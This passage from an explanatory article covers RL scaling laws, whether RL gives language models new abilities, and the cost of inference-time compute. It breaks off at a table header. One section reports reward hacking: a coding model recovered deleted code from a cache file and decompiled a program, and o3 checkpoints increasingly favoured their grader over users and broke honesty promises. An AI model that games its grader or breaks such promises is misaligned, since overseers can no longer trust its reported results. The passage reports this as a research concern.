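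Lambert also notes two large gaps in the study. It used a single set of mathematics problems, many of which an 8-billion-weight model could learn to solve by imitating worked solutions, and it gives no guidance on which base model to start from. A ceiling of 0.61 applies only to one model, one set of problems and one method.

### What the base model contributes

Tan and colleagues looked at the size of the base model. They ran RL on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, 63 training runs in all, and fitted the error rate $L$, the share of problems the model gets wrong, with

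$$\log L=-k(N)\log X+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}.$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $X$ is either compute or the number of training problems, and $E(N)$, $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ are constants fitted to the results. If $k=0.1$, ten times the compute would cut the error rate by about a fifth. Larger models had a higher $k$ and so learned faster, but this advantage began to level off beyond 32 billion weights. Early in training, the 32-billion-weight model even did better than the 72-billion one with the same compute, because it needed less compute per step and so completed more steps. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models, though these reached lower scores.

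Repeating problems made up for a shortage of them, up to a point. With total training held constant, models did about as well on a small set of problems repeated 25 times as on a large set seen once. At 100 repetitions they began to overfit, getting better at the training problems and worse at new ones.

Tan and colleagues' power law has no ceiling below 100%, because the error rate can keep shrinking, whereas Khatri and colleagues expect their model to stop improving at 61%. Both curves can fit well over the range that either team measured, but Khatri and colleagues tried a similar power law and found its fits less stable.

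Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied the amount of pretraining as well as the size of the base model. They used chess because doing this with full-sized language models would be far too expensive. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. Each move is four tokens: the piece, where it starts, where it goes, and a marker for special cases such as check. The models then learned to reason from worked examples, generated by software, that showed a tree of several plausible continuations followed by the best line. The reasoning consists only of moves. Finally, the models were trained with RL on chess puzzles, earning a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

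A pretrained model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, in this case the next part of a human player's move. It turned out to predict the results of RL remarkably well. The lower the loss, the higher the pass@1 after a given amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for small amounts and 0.99 for large ones. (At 1, the two orderings would match exactly.) The amount of pretraining also affected how quickly RL worked. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Shen and colleagues combine the two findings in one formula:

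$$R=f(L_{\text{pre}})+g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

Here $f$ converts the pretraining loss into a score at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute. $g$ depends on the number of weights $N$ and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens $T$.

This can help a developer decide how to split a total budget between pretraining and RL. Nearly all of a small budget should go to pretraining, since RL works badly on a weak model. As the budget grows, further pretraining helps less and less, and RL should get a larger share. For the model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. Shen and colleagues then used the formula to search through splits they had not tried, and the best share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to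 28% for one with 680 million.

These percentages may not apply to leading models, because the largest budget in the search was $10^{21}$ operations, about ten thousand times less than the pretraining of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Cursor's share for Composer 1.5, above 50%, is also outside the range. A company that starts from someone else's base model faces a different choice, because it didn't spend its own compute on pretraining. Still, one industry result agrees with the chess experiments. For its next model, Composer 2, Cursor gave the open model Kimi K2.5 some extra pretraining on code before RL. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL.

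The extra RL mainly improved the first attempt. For the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed almost flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, and using the same compute for pretraining often improved it more. Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model had favoured. The two effects partly cancel out in pass@16. Sharpening the model's existing preferences, by raising every probability to the same power, explained the changes only moderately well, which bears on whether RL adds abilities or only brings out existing ones.

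The models also came to consider more candidate moves without looking further ahead. Their candidate moves and predicted replies both improved, but the models still had trouble with lines longer than five moves.

Chess has fixed rules and a single best move in every puzzle, so Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with text. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion weights, mostly on mathematics, and saved 14 versions between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They then trained each version on the same worked examples, followed by RL on about 25,000 problems. The versions with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster. As in chess, the pretraining loss predicted the score better the more RL the model had received. This supports the general pattern, but because the experiment used only one model size, it doesn't show how best to split a budget.

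### Straight lines and short runs

Shen and colleagues' formula is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They call it local because most of their runs ended long before the scores levelled off.

The invented example from earlier shows what happens when someone extends the line. Halfway up, the curve of Khatri and colleagues has a slope of

$$(A-R_0)\,\frac{B\ln 10}{4}$$

per tenfold increase in compute, or 23 points in the example. A straight line from 41% at 2,000 GPU-hours therefore reaches 64% at 20,000, which is already above the ceiling of 61%. The actual curve is at 57%. At 2 million hours the line reaches 110%.

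Short runs also fail to show where the ceiling is. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula is nearly the same as

$$R(C)\approx R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}\,C^{B}.$$

Early in a run, only the fraction $(A-R_0)/C_{\text{mid}}^{B}$ affects the result, so a high ceiling with a distant midpoint looks just like a low ceiling with a near one. Suppose a second method has half the total gain and half the midpoint of the example, which gives it a ceiling of 41% and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 1,000 hours. After 200 hours the two methods stand at 24.6% and 24.3%, a difference that would be too small to distinguish from noise, but they end up 20 points apart. Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for their 20-million-weight model, the one size with long enough runs. There too, a lower pretraining loss went with a higher ceiling.

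The successful predictions by Khatri and colleagues reached only about two to three times as far as the data used to make them. They are good evidence for choosing between methods before a long run, but weaker evidence about a run a hundred times longer. The lack of data also limits broader comparisons. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on how RL scales.

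### Dividing an RL budget

A developer with a fixed amount of RL compute still has to decide how to use it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the budget in rollouts and write it as

$$C=B_p\times n\times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per step, $n$ the number of attempts at each, and $M$ the number of steps. They used about 120,000 hours on H200 chips and three base models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Their main experiments had an easy set of problems, which a base model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, and a hard set, which it solved in at most one attempt out of sixteen.

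With a small compute budget, few attempts per problem worked best because the model could then take more training steps. With a larger budget, more attempts worked better. The best number rose to about 512 for easy problems, with no further gain from going up to 2,048, and levelled off sooner for hard ones. The number of problems per step mattered much less.

On hard problems, extra attempts produce successes that the model would otherwise miss. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success only 15% of the time, but a group of 512 does more than 99% of the time. On easy problems, where successes are common from the start, extra attempts mainly make the model more reliable. Khatri and colleagues found no difference between 8 and 32 attempts, which seems at odds with these benefits, but they tested a much narrower range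 and kept the batch size fixed, so more attempts meant fewer problems.

Wilhelm and Kao also count the compute used for grading. They trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, using only two attempts per problem. With simple rules as graders, the 3-billion-weight model got its highest training reward when about 72% of the compute went to updates. With a second model grading each step of the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the budget. But the choice of grader made little difference to the final result. On two standard mathematics tests, the best accuracy with each type of grader ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%, a difference that could be chance with 500 questions.

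How large the model should be for a given RL budget is an open question for language models. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied it in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, using agents that learned two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, from scratch. The best model size grew roughly as $C^{0.43}$ in one game and $C^{0.44}$ in the other, where $C$ is compute. At ten times the compute, this implies a model about 2.7 times larger, trained on about 3.7 times as many frames. The rule held well enough to guide a run with 100 times the usual compute, which set a new record on Craftax. But at small budgets in Craftax, the best model size shrank for a while as compute grew, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has such a law. Their agents also started without pretraining, which is the source of most of what a language model brings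 to RL.

### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

All these curves measure success as judged by a grader. If the grader accepts bad work, the score can rise without the model improving. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named this as their top concern. For example, a coding agent may look up the solution in later versions of the same project.

Cursor ran into the problem while training Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, software removes a feature from a working program and the model has to write the feature again. The model once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code's definition. In another case, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. The model had become skilled enough to find shortcuts that a weaker one would have missed,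 and Cursor caught both cases with monitoring tools.

More worryingly, RL may teach a model a general habit of working for the grader. This is hard to detect because a model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends whenever the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, present a way to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, while the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If both copies then follow the grader, they write in opposite styles. When the team tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party,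 it correctly identified that party.

They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of an RL run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favoured the grader more when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. There was little or no such trend in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

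In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points over the run. These versions never became products, and the strength of the trend varied from task to task. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

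Højmark and colleagues expect more RL to make this worse, because working out what the grader rewards raises a model's score in almost every environment. Adding more varied tasks may not help, because a model that predicts its graders well gets full marks on those too.

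## Does reinforcement learning give a model new abilities?

A model that scores higher after RL may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The difference affects how far RL can raise accuracy. For example, a base model might solve 10% of a set of problems on the first attempt and 69% when it gets 256 attempts at each. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, first-attempt accuracy can't rise much above 69%, and going higher requires a better base model. If RL can find new solutions, accuracy could rise further, and more RL may be worth the cost.

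It makes sense to call an ability new if the base model would not have found the solution in an affordable number of attempts. Requiring that the base model had no chance at all would rule out every ability, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability and so could in principle write any proof or program. Software that picks tokens at random could do the same, given an astronomical number of attempts.

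### Giving the base model more attempts

The 10% and 69% figures come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL. Its mathematics tests used open base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and versions of them trained with RL to reach correct answers. The base and trained models got the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

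The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for code and picture-based mathematics. Over 450 steps of a training run that Yue and colleagues did themselves, pass@1 on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

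The base models could have guessed some correct answers. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, an easier test, and for five of the six they could judge on the AIME. The 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

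*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports something similar for a model with 1.5 billion weights. RL fixed 29 problems the model had been getting wrong, but the version without RL also solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The model mostly learned formatting from short RL runs, though longer runs added a modest gain in reasoning.

By contrast, a 7-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions outscored its base model no matter how many attempts each got. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in reasoning from outside the model, whereas RL draws on what the model already has. But their own RL run was short. Its 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, come to about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

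### Does longer training help?

In the main reply, *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia argued that RL does widen the range of problems a model can solve if training lasts long enough and includes subjects where the model starts out weak.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), by the same lead authors, describes a recipe for prolonged training. The team started with a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned from R1's solutions, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and when progress stalled, the team replaced the reference with the current model. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.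 Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the original model had been putting its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

Testing models on single attempts cannot settle the dispute. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, gave the released ProRL models and their starting model thousands of attempts at many of the same questions. Of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, and failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, RL had raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models reached 100%.

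On three types of puzzle, however, the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. So RL did enable the model to solve some new questions, as Liu and Diao's group had argued, but the model lost the ability to solve more than three questions for each one it gained.

Papers also disagree about how coverage changes over a training run. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL first narrows the range of solvable problems and later widens it. Wu and colleagues saw nearly the reverse on two benchmarks in a 300-step run, where coverage rose slightly midway and ended below where it began. That run may have been too short to reach the widening stage. The starting model also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a model taken from partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 improved.

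### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

For example, suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 50% to 95% and lowers its chance of solving another from 1% to 0%.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 50.0% |

First-attempt accuracy nearly doubles, but the old model does better when both models get five or more attempts. The ability to solve the second problem is at risk because most groups of 16 attempts at it contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them, while training on other problems may push it away from the right approach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies problems like this, which the model can solve only through repeated sampling, as the fragile ones.

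The opposite can also happen. If RL raised the success rate on the second problem from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1,024 would climb from 55% to nearly 100%. That would look like a new ability, though the model could already solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in one model. (They are not the group that wrote *IsoCompute Playbook*.) They trained Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion weights, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. They then sampled 1,024 answers to every test question.

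| Test | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@1,024 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Pass@1 rose on all six tests, while pass@1,024 rose on three and fell on three. The largest rise was on BoxNet, where the base model was weakest, which fits the argument of *ProRL*. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training raised the BoxNet score further, to 67%, but lowered pass@1,024 on CodeContests to 60.5%. Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, given the same mathematics training, lost coverage on four of the six tests.

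Several of these differences are fragile. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems that the RL-trained model never solved. The base model had solved one of them three times and the other once, in 1,024 attempts at each. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the RL-trained model solved only once. GPQA questions are multiple-choice, so a base model that guesses freely will eventually pick the right answer to every question. The RL-trained model's 97.5% probably means that it kept choosing the same wrong option on a few questions.

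### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues also counted the strategies each model used. For 240 questions, they took 16 answers from each model, had another language model describe the main strategy of each answer, and grouped answers that used the same one. Answers that differed only in notation or arithmetic slips counted as the same strategy. The base model used 3.24 strategies per question on average and the RL-trained model 2.66. In one programming question about finding close values in a list, the base model's 16 answers used three methods, while the trained model's 16 all used binary search.

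But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming task, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

This is weak evidence of invention because 16 answers are a small sample. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in 16 answers. A strategy it uses 17% of the time still has about a 5% chance of being missing. Suppose a model has ten rare strategies for a question and uses each 1% of the time. About 8.5% of a second batch of answers from the same model, with no training in between, would use a strategy missing from the first 16. The 12.7% would be more informative if compared with the same figure for a second batch from the base model.

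To explain their results, Cheng and colleagues treat an answer as two choices. Given a problem $x$, the model first picks a strategy $z$ and then carries it out to produce an answer $y$:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\;\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

RL favours strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference carries over to a new problem to the extent that the model represents the two as similar. If training goes on long enough, only the set $S$ of strategies with the most support from similar training problems survives. Within that set, the model keeps its old proportions:

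$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(z\mid x)}{\pi_0(S\mid x)}\quad\text{for } z \text{ in } S,\text{ and 0 otherwise.}$$

Suppose the base model uses three strategies 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and training reinforces only the first two. Their shares become 67% and 33%, and the third disappears. If a problem requires the first strategy and the model executes it perfectly, accuracy rises from 60% to 67%. If a problem requires the third, the model can no longer solve it.

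The theory shows that a change in preferences alone can produce both gains and losses in coverage. But it assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it can't rule out other changes.

### Outside the training subject

The same mechanism would let training in one subject help or harm another. After RL on mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of Cheng and colleagues' fourteen tests in other subjects and got worse on six. Its score rose from 29.4% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 54.3% to 66.1% on a planning test. But its scores fell for following instructions (66.2% to 59.6%) and using tools (30.9% to 22.7%). Gemma, trained on the same problems, improved on only four of the fourteen. Unlike Qwen, it got better at using tools and worse at planning. Both models did worse on the two tests of whether they refuse harmful requests.

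Forgetting can mean that a model still makes the right request but no longer stops after it, as one of Qwen's tool-use failures shows. Asked for facts about axolotls, the base model made one correct request to a database and stopped. The trained model made the same request, then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated the request, which the grader marked as wrong.

Training on worked examples did more damage. After imitating 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all fourteen tests and Qwen on ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL reinforces any strategy that works, whereas imitation reinforces only those the teacher used. Within mathematics, though, imitation can do better than RL. When Wu and colleagues applied both methods to the same base model with the same problems, pass@256 on Minerva rose from 63.2% to 66.9% after imitation but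 fell to 55.2% after RL.

### When a solution takes a million attempts

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt and $10 per million tokens, a solution costs about $100,000 on average. If RL raises the chance to 1%, the average cost falls to $10. For someone paying for those tokens, the model has gained an ability, although a theorist could say that RL added nothing because the base model could already produce the solution.

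Checking the answers makes the difference larger. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and the verifier wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, it will accept about a hundred wrong answers for each right one. With the same verifier and a 1% success rate, nearly every accepted answer is right. A high pass@k at very large k therefore has little practical value without a very reliable verifier.

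Getting RL to find something so rare is harder. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tiny models in a world of text puzzles. For example, a key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed twice the model should try a hammer. If the base model rarely made this switch, a run of about 100,000 attempts didn't teach it to, and it used the hammer even less often afterward. With four to eight times as many attempts, the model learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs. In most runs, it learned to do so either for every kind of obstacle or for none.

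The best predictor of whether the model learned the rare action was the number of groups expected to contain at least one success with it. With about 35 such groups, the model had an even chance of learning the action. If that number held for a one-in-a-million solution, which is a large assumption, RL would need about 35 million attempts, nearly seven times as many as R1-Zero had. At the prices above, those attempts would cost $3.5 million, as much as finding 35 solutions by sampling, so RL would be worth the money only if the developer expected many similar problems.

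Partial credit can make the search much easier. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had to produce a target sequence that it initially wrote only about 0.5% of the time. Training failed with a pass-or-fail reward, but when the reward depended on how close each attempt came, the success rate rose to nearly 50%.

RL can also get past the limit on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the base model gets each right 25% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. Raising each step to 90% raises the whole task to 35%. The model could already do each step some of the time, but it can now complete a task it almost never completed before. This may be why RL results for agents differ from those for models answering single questions. Yue and colleagues suggested that RL on tasks with many rounds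 of interaction might get past the limit they had found, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that RL-trained agents consistently outperform their base models as the number of attempts grows.

Most of the evidence for a strict limit comes from small models, and larger models may lose less. In the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, two models with 14 billion weights lost 23 questions each, while one gained 8 and the other 16. The smaller ProRL model lost 175. The models' training recipes also differed, so size may not be the reason.

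OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is far beyond anything tested in these experiments. No base model would plausibly have found it in 1,024 attempts, so it is evidence that such tests do not show the limit of what an RL-trained system can do. It is weaker evidence that RL itself invents methods, because the system also relied on heavy inference-time scaling, and a model can build a long proof from familiar steps it has learned to carry out reliably.

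## What does extra thinking per question buy?

Guided search is a fourth way to spend more tokens on a question, besides a longer chain of thought, repeated attempts and teams of agents. Software steers the model while it is still writing and drops weak lines of reasoning early. The four methods differ in how long the user waits, how much memory the chips need, and how much they depend on recognising a right answer.

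### A longer chain of thought

A reasoning model ends its chain of thought by writing a special marker. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple technique called budget forcing, in which software controls when the reasoning ends. The software can insert the marker early so that the model moves on to its answer, or block the marker and add the word "Wait" to get more reasoning. The model s1-32B scored higher on reasoning tests when the software made it think for longer.

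At a fixed price per token, generating ten times as many tokens costs ten times as much. It also takes at least ten times as long, because the model must finish each token before starting the next. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes nearly 17 minutes.

Long chains also fill the chip's memory. For every token so far, each layer of the network keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use to refer back to it. This store is the key-value cache, and each token adds

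$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head size}\times\text{bytes per number}.$$

A layer's heads are the parts that process earlier text in parallel. A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 245,760 bytes of cache per token, or about 25 GB for 100,000 tokens. A chip with 80 GB of memory could hold three such caches, with hardly any room left for the model.

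The chip also has to read the cache for every new token. Over a chain of $n$ tokens, it reads about $n^2/2$ tokens' worth of cache, so a chain twice as long needs four times as much reading. Ten chains of 10,000 tokens need a tenth of the reading that one chain of 100,000 does. A chip can read the weights once for many users' chains, but each chain has its own cache, so long chains reduce the number of users a chip can serve at once.

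The arithmetic grows too. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate the operations needed for each token as

$$2\,(N+2\,L\,d\,n),$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the width of each layer and $n$ the number of tokens so far. Take an illustrative model with 70 billion weights, 60 layers and a width of 8,192. From about 71,000 tokens onwards, looking back over the text takes more arithmetic than everything else the model does.

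### Many attempts at one question

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which gives the earlier formula for pass@k, $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p=1\%$, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. With $p=0.1\%$, that chance falls to 9.5%, and reaching 63% takes 1,000 attempts.

The formula holds for one problem at a time, and applying it to a benchmark's average success rate greatly overestimates how many problems extra attempts will solve. Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The model fixed some bugs almost every time, others once in a hundred attempts, and many never. If every bug had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would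 have been enough to fix 58%.

That mixture also explains the shape of the curve. A problem with success rate $p$ is usually solved once the number of attempts reaches about $1/p$. If a benchmark's problems are spread evenly over success rates of one in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of new problems. Many of the models that Brown and colleagues tested came close to this pattern from one attempt to 10,000. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of them even with 10,000 attempts.

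Attempts at a question can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest. They can also share the part of the cache that holds the question. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared voting among parallel attempts with a longer chain of thought, using a model from the s1 family on school mathematics. The longer chain needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

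Repeated attempts can also make a weak model the cheaper choice. At 2024 prices, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark and fixed 29.6% of the bugs. One attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%.

### Picking the right answer

All of this assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. For software, a set of tests can usually do this, but the tests can be faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Among 122 of the programming problems, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

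Without a mechanical check, most of the gain from extra attempts disappears. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, by the score of a second model, and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. When the team read 105 chains of thought behind correct answers on an easier test, more than 90% were sound, so most of the right answers were not lucky guesses and a better judge would have had sound reasoning to recognize.

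Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Take the square-root equation from the first section, where adding all four roots of the quartic gives the tempting wrong answer 0. Suppose a model finds the true root in 30% of attempts, answers 0 in 40%, and scatters the rest among other answers. A vote among 100 attempts is then right only about 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right. If no wrong answer came up in more than 10% of attempts, the vote among 100 would be right nearly every time. A verifier that substitutes each candidate into the equation needs the right answer to turn up only once, however common the wrong one is.

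### Guided search

Independent attempts waste tokens when an early mistake ruins the rest of the solution. Guided search is meant to avoid this by scoring unfinished attempts and continuing only the best. The best-known early study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tested it with a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from MATH.

They first trained a grader for single steps without human labels. They had the model finish each partial solution many times and used the results to estimate how promising each step was. The grader then guided a method called beam search. For example, the model writes 16 different first steps, and the search keeps the four that the grader scores highest. The model continues each of these in four ways, which makes 16 candidates again, and the process repeats for up to 40 rounds. In a variant called lookahead search,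 the model writes a few steps further before the grader scores each candidate. Looking $k$ steps ahead multiplies the computation by $k+1$.

With few samples, beam search clearly beat sampling complete answers and choosing the one the grader scored highest. By 256 samples, beam search had lost most of that advantage and often did worse. Lookahead search, the most thorough method, generally did worst for the compute it used. Snell and colleagues attribute these results to the grader, because a more intensive search is also better at finding text that the grader overrates. Some of the top-scoring solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

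The effect varied with difficulty, which the team measured by how often the model solved each problem in 2,048 attempts. On the easiest two fifths of the problems, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two fifths, it consistently beat independent attempts. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues also trained a model to revise its own answers. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so software had to choose from the whole sequence instead of taking the last answer. Easy problems did best with the whole budget spent on revisions, and hard ones with a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. By choosing the method to suit the difficulty, the team could match the results of independent attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute needed to estimate difficulty, which at 2,048 attempts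 per problem would far exceed the saving, so a practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

The same paper gave the small model extra compute and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered directly. The small model did better on problems it could already solve some of the time, if it had few questions to answer relative to the amount of its pretraining. The larger model did better on the hardest problems.

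Guided search takes longer than many parallel attempts but less time than one long chain. The partial attempts advance together, but each round has to finish before the grader can score it. Guided search also needs chip memory for the caches of all surviving attempts and compute for the grader.

### Teams of agents

An agent that works for hours eventually fills its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Its software then compacts the history by keeping selected parts or having the model write a summary. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi (2026) shows that writing such a summary is mathematically equivalent to sending a short message without knowing which questions the recipient will use it to answer, so known limits on communication apply. If the agent later needs to know only whether it has seen a given item before, a nearly optimal record is a Bloom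 filter, a compact table that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports a match for an item that wasn't stored. For most work, though, a short summary inevitably loses some information.

Compaction saves a lot of memory. For the model in the earlier example, a history of 10 million tokens would need a cache of about 2,460 GB. If the software summarizes the history whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens, the cache never exceeds 32 GB.

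A team of agents spreads the history over many context windows, one per agent, and the agents send one another messages. The team finishes sooner if the work divides well, but the memory needed grows with the number of agents, and every message uses tokens to write and to read. Some users already pay for this routinely. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer named Steinberger whose 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each per month, or about $3,000 each with optimisation.

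### Where the curves flatten

The two studies from 2024 came out before o1 and the reasoning models that followed it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested newer models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran three generations of models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with five runs per task. They also used data from two cybersecurity tests of ten models, some of which overlapped with the first group. The models could submit an answer up to 999 times, and compaction let them continue past their context limits. The table combines these results with those in AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

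| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Limit in these tests | Where the curve flattened |
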